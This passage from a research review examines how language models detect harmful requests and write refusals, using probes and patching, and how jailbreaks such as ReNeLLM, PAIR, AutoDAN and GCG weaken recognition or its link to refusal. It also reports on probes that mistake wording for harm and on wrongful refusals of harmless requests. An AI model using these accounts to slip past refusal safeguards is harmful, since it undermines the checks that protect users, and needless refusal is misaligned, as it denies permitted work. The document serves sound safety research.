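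Two distinct signals could still arise independently, each from the words of the prompt. Weng and colleagues looked for a route from one to the other by examining what each module adds to the residual stream in 18 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an instruction-trained version of it. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

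The researchers mainly used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, each paired with a harmless request of similar sentence structure. They trained probes on 70 of these pairs and tested them on the other 30. Each layer had one probe for its attention update and another for its MLP update. In the instruction-trained models, they took both updates at the position just before the first word of the reply.

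Averaged over layers, the attention probes had a higher AUROC than the MLP probes in all 36 models, with the widest gap in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, whereas adding the MLP updates made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. The MLP updates contained information about harm, but the MLP may have been repeating information that attention had already brought to that position.

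Refusal writing, which is how strongly a module pushes the model toward refusal words over compliance words, had the opposite distribution. In every instruction-trained model, the MLPs together contributed more refusal writing than the attention modules, and the MLPs' largest contributions came near the end of the network.

### What training adds

Probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in base models, which have not been trained to refuse, as in instruction-trained ones. Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, did not systematically improve AUROC for either kind of module.

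It did change refusal writing. Net writing by the MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, and net writing by attention rose in 12. These figures are net because some layers push towards refusal and others push against it. Weng and colleagues therefore also divided the total negative writing by the total positive writing, so a value of 1 means the two cancel completely. They then compared the positive writing for refusal words with the writing for 16 control word lists of the same size, to check whether the modules had merely begun to write more strongly in every direction.

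| Measure | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative writing divided by positive, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing divided by positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Refusal writing relative to control words, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Refusal writing relative to control words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23% | 64% |

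One weakness of the comparison is that only the instruction-trained models received their usual chat template. The researchers measured the base models at the last token of the input, where a model without a template may have little reason to begin a reply, let alone a refusal. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in a pair the same plain-text prompt and reading the same token. Net MLP writing was again higher after post-training in all six. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen3.5-9B.

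The shift towards late layers appeared much less consistently. The last quarter's share grew in only two of the six pairs, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly, from 25% to 23%. The rise from 23% to 64% was measured in models running in their normal chat format, so at least part of it depends on that format.

Post-training can also change how a model represents harm without changing the AUROC, because the direction that separates two groups of prompts can move while the groups remain equally easy to separate. *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed such directions through the training of OLMo, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions. Directions from any stage of post-training steered the finished model much better than directions from late in pretraining, which had a modest effect. For refusal, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a direction from the base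 model generally could not steer the trained one. Pretraining seems to supply usable information about harm, and later training seems to reshape that information while connecting it to refusal.

### Recognition and writing during reasoning

Six of the models, from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Weng and colleagues tested whether harm was readable from the hidden states before the reasoning, at three points within it, and just before the answer. It was readable at every point, though less clearly in the middle. They suggest that hidden states there also have to represent the content of the task, which would weaken the signal.

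The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, its median jumped to 16.76 points, where each point multiplies the odds of refusal words over compliance words by about 2.7. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same position was 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention. The jump therefore does not require generated reasoning, and seems to happen when the model has to choose its first visible word.

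The measure itself may partly explain this timing. Words such as "Sorry" rarely come next in the middle of a line of reasoning, so a model could be moving towards refusal there without raising their scores. Still, the result shows that harm can remain readable for a long time before the model begins to favour the words of a refusal.

### Testing the link by patching

The measurements so far don't show that the information about harm from attention causes the MLPs to write a refusal. Weng and colleagues tested whether it does by copying updates between the matched prompts. In one direction, they ran a harmless request but replaced the attention updates in a few chosen layers with those from its harmful partner. They let the rest of the model run normally and measured how far the final score moved towards refusal.

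Next, they repeated the transplant and also reset the MLP updates in certain later layers to their values from the untouched run. If the transplanted information acts through those MLPs, resetting them should undo its effect. For example, if the refusal score is −6 for the harmless request, 4 after the transplant and −3 after the reset, then the transplant raised the score by 10 points and the reset lowered it by 7, blocking 70% of the effect.

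The actual figures for models answering without reasoning varied a good deal.

| Model | Blocked, harmful updates into a harmless request | Blocked, harmless updates into a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | No clear effect to block |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% |

Transplanting attention updates from harmful requests into harmless ones also changed the models' replies. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless requests in the untouched run, 58 after the transplant and 16 after the reset. For Qwen3-8B, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. Transplants in the other direction had a smaller effect. With attention updates from harmless requests, Gemma4-12B answered 22 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4. When the models reasoned before replying, transplants in either direction barely affected their replies.

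Resetting any later module might move a run back towards its original result, so the researchers ran two controls on three models. In the first, they chose the layers using half of the prompt pairs and tested them on the other half. Resetting later MLP updates blocked 26.5% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma4-12B. The second control reset attention updates in the same layers, which blocked 19.2% of the effect in Gemma4-12B and strengthened it in the other two models. The low MLP figure for Llama-3.1-8B came from resetting just two layers, which suggests that its refusal writing is spread across more layers.

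The other control reset randomly chosen MLP layers after the transplant. In Qwen3-8B, this blocked about 30% of the effect, less than half as much as resetting the selected layers did. In Gemma4-12B, resetting random layers blocked 84% of the effect in one direction, compared with 87% for the selected layers. The experiments support a route from attention through later MLPs in these three models, but the route doesn't always depend on a particular set of MLP layers, and in Qwen3.5-9B most of the effect took some other path.

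The experiments also leave some doubt about what attention passes on. A transplanted update contains everything that attention copied from the harmful request, including its subject matter. It may even contain the beginnings of a refusal, since attention at the end of the prompt can draw on earlier template tokens, where refusal may already have started to form. The transplant shows that the model uses something in these updates, but not that it uses the same information as the probe.

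### What a list of refusal words can miss

All of the refusal-writing results depend on two lists of eight words. The refusal list includes "I", "sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The word "I" is a concern because many helpful replies also begin with it. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the main analyses on three models with three other sets of words. One set used only "I" on the refusal side, following Arditi and colleagues. For the other two, they chose words that distinguished each model's actual refusals from its actual answers, using prompts not used elsewhere in the analysis.

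MLP writing was higher after post-training in all 12 combinations of model and word list, and MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of them. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longer list built from its own replies, where attention scored 7.73 and the MLPs 7.16. So the increase from training doesn't depend on one choice of words, but the finding that MLPs write more than attention is a little less secure.

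A module may trigger a refusal without promoting any refusal word itself, a deeper problem that a different list can't solve. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) found heads of this kind in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. A "gate" head in an intermediate layer set off later "amplifier" heads, which strengthened the push towards refusal. The gate accounted for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output in Qwen3-8B. Yet in all three models, disabling the gate suppressed most of the later contributions that the researchers tested. Such a gate would have a refusal-writing score of almost zero.

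The amplifiers are attention heads too, and other evidence also suggests that attention heads help produce refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identified "detection" heads and "refusal" heads in six models, then swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts. In five of the models, the refusal heads' contribution moved in the expected direction. Putting neutral output into a harmful run accounted for 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference between the runs, and putting harmful output into a neutral run accounted for 39.4% to 70.6%.

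These results needn't contradict the finding about MLPs. Weng and colleagues measured each attention module as a whole, and even after post-training, attention's negative contributions outweighed its positive ones. Individual heads could push strongly towards refusal while others in the same model cancelled them out. This would also fit Deng and colleagues' finding that safety heads and continuation heads work against each other. Assigning recognition to attention and refusal to MLPs is a useful approximation, but the claim that recognition comes earlier and refusal later is better supported.

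Recognition of harm may also have to persist beyond a single pass through the model to lead to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 raised the probability of refusal words at that layer, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When the researchers added the direction again for every token the model generated, refusals returned, with a recovery score of 0.65, where 1 is full recovery.

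### Readable information that a model does not use

Harm is about as readable in the base models as in the trained ones, but very little refusal writing follows. A similar gap exists outside safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) looked at mathematical and coding problems that are unsolvable as posed. Models often tried to answer these problems even though their hidden states distinguished them from solvable ones. Across 11 models, the direction for "this is impossible" had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals, so recognizing that a problem was impossible had little connection to the mechanism for declining requests.

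The same could be true of harm in a jailbroken model. If a wrapper removed only the part of the harm signal that the model normally acts on, a probe could still detect harm from the rest.

### Four attacks on two scores

To compare jailbreaks, Weng and colleagues gave each prompt two scores. The perception score P averages the outputs of the attention probes over selected layers, after putting the layers on a common scale. The decision score D averages the refusal signal that selected MLP layers write. Plain harmful requests that the models refused scored high on both, and ordinary requests that they answered scored low on both.

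The researchers then plotted group averages for four attacks in three models. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in an innocent-looking task, had the lowest perception scores, fairly low decision scores and the highest success rate. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly revises the request, and AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable jailbreak text, lowered perception scores less. Both still had weak decision scores and succeeded often. GCG, which appends a string found by automated search, left refusal writing close to its level for plain harmful requests and succeeded less often.

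ReNeLLM therefore looks like a failure of recognition, while PAIR and AutoDAN look more like failures to turn recognition into refusal. The GCG result is harder to interpret because the average for each attack includes failed attempts. When a suffix fails and the model refuses, the model's refusal writing should look normal. The average therefore doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who saw a suffix suppress the refusal direction in a small Qwen model.

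ReNeLLM's low perception score may mean that the model's information about harm faded, or that it took a form the probes were not trained to detect. The probes were trained on short, plain requests, which look nothing like ReNeLLM's nested tasks.

The evidence conflicts most directly on PAIR. In *HARC*, Llama-3.1-8B lost the harmfulness signal on successful PAIR prompts while the refusal signal stayed active, almost the reverse of the pattern Weng and colleagues found. *HARC* measured harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at a template token, using directions in the whole hidden state. Weng and colleagues measured updates from individual modules at the end of the prompt, and their set of PAIR prompts included failed attempts. PAIR also rewrites each request differently, so two collections of PAIR prompts may differ considerably. Both accounts of PAIR will remain uncertain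 until someone applies both methods to the same prompts.

The harmfulness and refusal signals can also return after the model has started to comply. *HARC* averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and found that both signals were strong again under PAIR and a role-play persona, even though the models kept answering. The signals recovered only partly under an attack disguised as computer code.

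### Acting on the signals

Weng and colleagues found that harmless requests the models wrongly refused had higher perception scores than similar requests they answered, and usually higher decision scores. Their perception scores were still below those of plainly harmful requests. A wrong refusal can therefore start from a mild overestimate of harm.

The researchers used both scores in a method called Sentinel. Before a reply begins, a classifier predicts whether the prompt will lead to a jailbreak, a correct refusal, a wrong refusal or a normal answer. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. The researchers tested it on eight models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, mostly using prompts that had already caused errors. Sentinel cut the jailbreak success rate from 96% to 35% and the rate of wrong refusals from 89% to 56%. Adding the safety reminder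 to every prompt cut jailbreak success slightly more, to 30%, but left wrong refusals at 85%.

Sentinel also tests whether the two signals contain different information. Its error rate, averaged over jailbreaks, wrong refusals and ordinary requests, was 30.3% with both signals, 35.0% with refusal writing alone and 38.1% with recognition alone. The advantage of using both shrank when the researchers compressed each signal into a single number. Using both still beat the better single signal in six of the eight models, and the average improvement across all eight was 1.5 percentage points.

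*HARC* fine-tuned models so that harmful content activates the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and during the reply. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This drop is consistent with the idea that jailbreaks often exploit a weak connection between recognizing harm and refusing. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which would make a model more resistant even if that connection were not the main weakness.

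## Whether probes read harm or only wording

Most of the evidence that a model still recognizes harm during a jailbreak comes from probes. A probe only has to separate the two groups of prompts in its training data, and harmful and harmless prompts tend to differ in more than harm. Among the instructions that Chang and colleagues used to compute harm directions, 84% of the harmful ones and 19% of the harmless ones ended in a word. The others presumably ended in punctuation, so a probe at the last token could do well by detecting a full stop. For most pairs of models with the same training recipe, the prompts' scores along these directions had a correlation of about 0.99, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers corrected for the final token.

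### A collapse on unseen datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far probes depend on such cues. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, and took as input the last token's hidden state in the last layer. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets.

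They then tested probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
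|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

One possible reason is that a probe could succeed on the training data by treating questions as harmful, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. AdvBench's harmful prompts are mainly instructions, so such a probe would label most of them harmless.

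The accuracy figures may also make the probes look worse than they are. Accuracy here depends on a fixed threshold, so it can fall to zero if a new dataset lowers every score, even if the AUROC stays high.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, with no access to a language model. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary, though the probes may use different cues from the classifier.

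### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether probes detect harm or only wording. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent while preserving grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb might become one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

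GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts to remove the instructional phrasing they had inherited. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless AdvBench-based prompts that the probe classified correctly rose from 20.6% before paraphrasing to 96.0% after. Across three models and two datasets, the share rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes had learned to associate instructional phrasing with harm.

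The recovery is weaker evidence than the original failure, because a probe that classifies everything as harmless once the phrasing changes would also score close to 100%. The experiment lacks a comparison set of harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probe still flagged those, it would be detecting some harm as well as form. The rewriting instructions also called for replacement words that resembled the originals, which produced some odd phrases unlike anything in the harmless training data.

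Individual words also affect the probes. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a computer process. Changing the kind of probe made little difference. With one of the models, logistic regression and a small neural network classified only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten prompts correctly. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98% on familiar data.

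### Information that these probes may have missed

The models may still have information about harm that the probes miss. Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where a model, like a probe, can tell harmful prompts from safe ones by their wording.

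They also plotted the hidden states along their directions of greatest variation and found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites clustered together. Information about harm could still lie along a direction with less variation. But if phrasing alone was enough to separate a probe's training data, the probe could fit that data without using this information.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words as 250 safe ones, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. Probes on four base models, which had received no refusal training, had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The hidden states therefore contained information about harm that this classifier couldn't get from the text.

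The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly read the appearance of harm.

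Thresholds also transferred badly. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This makes it more likely that shifted scores caused some of the collapse in Wang and colleagues' tests.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found a stable linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models, including some whose refusal mechanism had been removed, and the direction worked on three held-out benchmarks. It also warns against relying on AUROC alone, because one safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

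### Leaving whole datasets out

Researchers can make the usual test harder by training a probe on every dataset except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this leave-one-dataset-out test to a benchmark of jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents, and harmless text. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary testing to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

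Part of the problem is that hidden states reveal where a prompt came from. A classifier could tell which of 17 datasets a prompt belonged to 89% of the time, and 11 of those datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset is enough to tell whether a prompt from one of them is harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

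When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source datasets, average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions barely changed accuracy. Some of what distinguishes the datasets apparently also distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks and three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B). They ranked the harmful prompts in nine of the benchmarks against one shared pool of harmless prompts. A plain probe on Llama had an average AUROC of 0.898, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

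They then added a short text after each prompt and read the hidden state at the end of that text. Some texts asked the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign. Others asked it to classify the prompt as "A" or "B" without explaining what the letters meant. The rest gave an unrelated fact or told the model to read carefully. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, from adding each text.

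| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

With the real labels, AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama and Gemma, results with the empty labels were within two points of those with the real ones. Qwen had less room to improve, since its average was already about 0.94. The gain from the A/B version can't come from alarming words in the added text, because there are none.

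The real labels did matter at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts. On Llama, they raised the share of harmful prompts the probe caught by an average of 19.6 percentage points, while the empty labels lowered it by 8.4. On HarmBench, AUROC reached about 0.9 with both kinds of label, but at the strict threshold the probe caught 44.8% of the prompts with the real labels and 4.5% with the empty ones.

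David and Fomin do not determine why asking for an undefined classification helps. It may make every property of a prompt easier to read, or it may specifically engage what the model learned in safety training. They also do not claim that their probes read true harmfulness. Leaving out a dataset rules out cues peculiar to that dataset, but a probe could still rely on cues that attack prompts share across datasets, such as alarming words or an insistent tone.

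Their result also shows that a model may be able to extract information about harm from a prompt even when probe readings at the usual position are low. On Gemma without any added text, the harm directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A direction computed from the other datasets separated a left-out dataset's harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding any of the texts to the same prompts raised the AUROC to about 0.93. This doesn't show whether the model extracts that information in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to classify anything.

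### High and low readings during a jailbreak

These findings weaken both conclusions that researchers draw from probes during jailbreaks. A high score may be due to the attack's style, and a low one may mean only that the probe was given text unlike its training data. Testing harmless requests in the same wrapper can help tell these cases apart. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0.5 gives plain harmful requests an average score of 0.9 and plain harmless ones 0.1. The scores below are invented and assume little variation around each average.

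| Wrapped harmful requests | Wrapped harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | The probe still separates the requests |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | The probe is responding to the wrapper |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | The probe still separates the requests, but the threshold no longer fits |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The information has faded, or taken a form the probe can't read |

If a study measured only harmful requests, recognition would appear to survive in both top rows and fail in both bottom rows. The earlier finding that 75% of successful persuasion prompts looked harmful inside Qwen2 would be much stronger if harmless requests using the same kind of persuasion scored low. The low perception scores that Weng and colleagues found for ReNeLLM need the same comparison.

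*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measured how much a jailbreak template can lower a probe's score on the same request. Probes at the last prompt token of three models caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. When Doda put those requests into jailbreak templates, the probes caught 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral-7B and 64% in OLMo3-7B. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the same probe flagged harm at the request's own tokens.

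That does not prove that recognition survived, because the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Doda got better results from a model of how hidden states change over the whole user message. Trained only on plain prompts, it caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, with false alarms on 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. Hidden states outside the last token evidently contained information useful for detecting these jailbreaks. Some of that information may have concerned the jailbreak wrapper, however, since the XSTest prompts had none.

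Another possible cause of low readings is that an attacker optimized the prompts against the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that this can lower the probe's signal.

### Controls for a sound test

The most relevant comparison for jailbreaks is between harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper. Computing the AUROC within each wrapper prevents the wrapper alone from separating the groups. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 6,269 prompts that could serve as a template. Starting from both harmful and harmless prompts, they varied the goal within a fixed framing, then varied the framing for a fixed goal.

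Farzam and colleagues also trained a small network to split hidden states into one part for the goal and another for the framing. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the part meant for it, and the framing explained 18%. In the part meant for framing, the goal explained 18% and the framing 22%. The two kinds of information are only partly separable, so a probe for harm may well pick up some framing even with careful training.

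Tests on plain prompts also need hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or form. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) matched harmful and harmless requests by topic and subtracted within each pair, so that a harm direction would not partly represent chemistry, for example. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started from 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly discarded the half that a word-based classifier could most easily tell from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests that shared topics and had a similar form. Hard negatives can also change the layer at which harm seems to appear. In a study of several languages, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that the layers where probes best separated harmful prompts from hard negatives were much later than those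 for easy negatives.

To support a claim about jailbreaks in general, a study should leave whole families of attack out of the probe's training data. Leaving out one dataset may not be enough if a similar one remains. In Fomin's benchmark, AdvBench and HarmBench were the two sets of plain harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin left them out of training one at a time and 44.6% when both were left out.

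Kirch and colleagues tested their probes for jailbreak success on new attacks by leaving out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, though probes on Ministral-8B did consistently better. All the methods used the same 300 harmful requests, so the difficulty came from the attacks rather than from new subject matter.

A probe that passes these tests shows only that information is present, so a study also needs a causal test, preferably one that restores the signal while the wrapper is in place. The study should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Refusal alone is a poor measure of success because a model may refuse based on wording, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with harmless role-play. A better measure is the model's answer to a question about harm, as in the reply-inversion test.

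## Role-play, persuasion and other framing

Role-play, persuasion and similar framing attacks use ordinary language and usually state the request openly. A model could therefore recognize the harm as easily as it would without the framing, but researchers who have measured this disagree about whether it does. They tested open-weight models, nearly all with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Evidence that framing lowers the harm signal

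In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) conclude that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model. According to the 2024 preprint, they combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak, most from Wei and colleagues' collection, and tested four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words and structure. They then took the usual difference of averages at a middle layer, on the tag that ends the instruction, and measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of jailbreaks that had succeeded.

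For most models, the similarity at the end of the instruction was clearly lower than for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop also didn't match how well an attack worked. Two of the largest drops came from wrappers that hid the request among unrelated writing tasks, but one of these wrappers succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A wrapper that cast the model as an evil confidant succeeded on 97% in Qwen 14B with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues infer that lowering the harm signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

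Ball and colleagues checked their direction by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse. But a refusal direction would pass the same test, and refusal may already be forming at the end-of-instruction tag. They were aware of this problem and computed a second direction from hidden states averaged over the whole instruction. The drops were smaller with this second direction in every model except MPT 7B, so part of the original drop may have been a loss of refusal.

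*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, used probes instead of cosine similarity. They tested seven attacks on five models: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. Their probe data consisted of 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, each paired with a harmless counterpart written by GPT-4. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. They trained three kinds of probe on the last token of the prompt at every layer, and held back 30% of the pairs for testing.

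The probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe in roughly the first ten layers. This is weak evidence, because in Llama-2 7B the probes didn't approach 99% accuracy on plain prompts until about the tenth layer. The attacks differed in the later layers, which are more informative. In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified three attacks that embed the request in a larger task or story (ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception) as safe throughout. They classified PAIR and AutoDAN as safe early on but harmful by the final layers. He and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a shift towards the region of safe prompts, but note that some successful attacks stay close to the harmful ones.

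They also converted the probes' directions into words. Two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the harmful end. A "safe" reading from these probes may mean the model is about to comply, whether or not it has recognized the harm.

### Evidence that it remains

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *JBShield*. They argue that models recognize harm in jailbreak prompts much as they do in plain ones, and that jailbreaks work by activating a second concept that favours compliance. They tested nine attacks on Mistral-7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 32,600 jailbreak prompts in all.

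Each "concept" is a direction in the hidden states of the last token. For the harm concept, the researchers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and found the single direction that best summarized the differences. They found the jailbreak concept in the same way, from pairs of jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the harm score is

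harm score = cos(h − harmless average, harm direction)

The harm concept counts as active if the score passes a threshold, which the researchers set to separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones. The jailbreak concept has its own threshold, and the detector flags a prompt only when both concepts are active.

Across the five models, the detector's accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99 on AutoDAN, whose prompts use role-play, and 0.77 to 0.98 on PAIR. It was 0.82 to 0.99 on jailbreaks that users shared online. Most of these prompts must have scored above the harm threshold for the detector to do so well.

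Zhang and colleagues also extracted a separate harm direction for each attack and converted it into words. In Mistral-7B, the directions for plain harmful prompts and PAIR prompts both gave words such as "caution" and "warning". The AutoDAN direction gave "character" and "persona" as well as "caution". The direction for prompts that users had shared gave "understood" and "received", which have no obvious connection with harm. In Llama-2 7B, the direction for plain harmful prompts gave "Sorry" and "cannot", so in that model at least, the harm concept looks much like refusal.

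### How far the measures explain the disagreement

All three groups read a token at or near the end of the prompt, so the choice of token explains little. The formulas differ more. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, harmless prompts averaged (1, 1), harmful prompts averaged (3, 1), and a long story moved a harmful request to (3, 4). Suppose the same story moves a harmless request to (1, 4). The harm direction is (1, 0), and a probe might place its boundary at a projection of 2, halfway between the two averages.

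| Prompt | Hidden state | Cosine similarity | Cosine after subtracting the harmless average | Projection | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3 | Harmful |
| Wrapped harmful | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3 | Harmful |
| Wrapped harmless | (1, 4) | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | Safe |

Ball and colleagues used the plain cosine, which gives the wrapped harmful request a score of only 0.60. Zhang and colleagues would give it 0.55, also far below the plain harmful request, but would still count the concept as active if the threshold were 0.5. The same hidden state can therefore support both conclusions, because Ball and colleagues measured how far the signal fell, while Zhang and colleagues checked whether it was still above a threshold.

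The difference between cosine and projection cannot explain He and colleagues' results. Each of their three probes projects the hidden state onto one axis and applies a boundary, so unrelated content from a wrapper would not change the result. When the probes classify a ReNeLLM prompt as safe in every layer, its hidden state must have moved along that axis. *HARC* also used projections and found that some attacks lowered the harmfulness signal.

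Much of the remaining disagreement comes from testing different attacks. Zhang et al. and He et al. both tested PAIR and AutoDAN on Llama-2 7B and found the harmful signal late in the model. Zhang et al. tested nine attacks, but none of the three that looked safe throughout the model in He et al.'s tests.

The choice of layer may also affect the results. Ball and colleagues read layer 16 in the 7B models and layer 20 in the larger ones, while Zhang and colleagues took their words for the Vicuna models from layers 23 and 26. If framed requests look safe in early layers and harmful in later ones, as PAIR and AutoDAN requests did in Llama-2 7B, a reading from a middle layer could miss the change.

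### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

None of these comparisons shows how much of a reading comes from the wrapper itself. To address this, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, put matched harmful and harmless requests into the same role-play. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, with the same topic, grammar and requested format. They placed both versions in four wrappers that presented the task as professional or academic analysis. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

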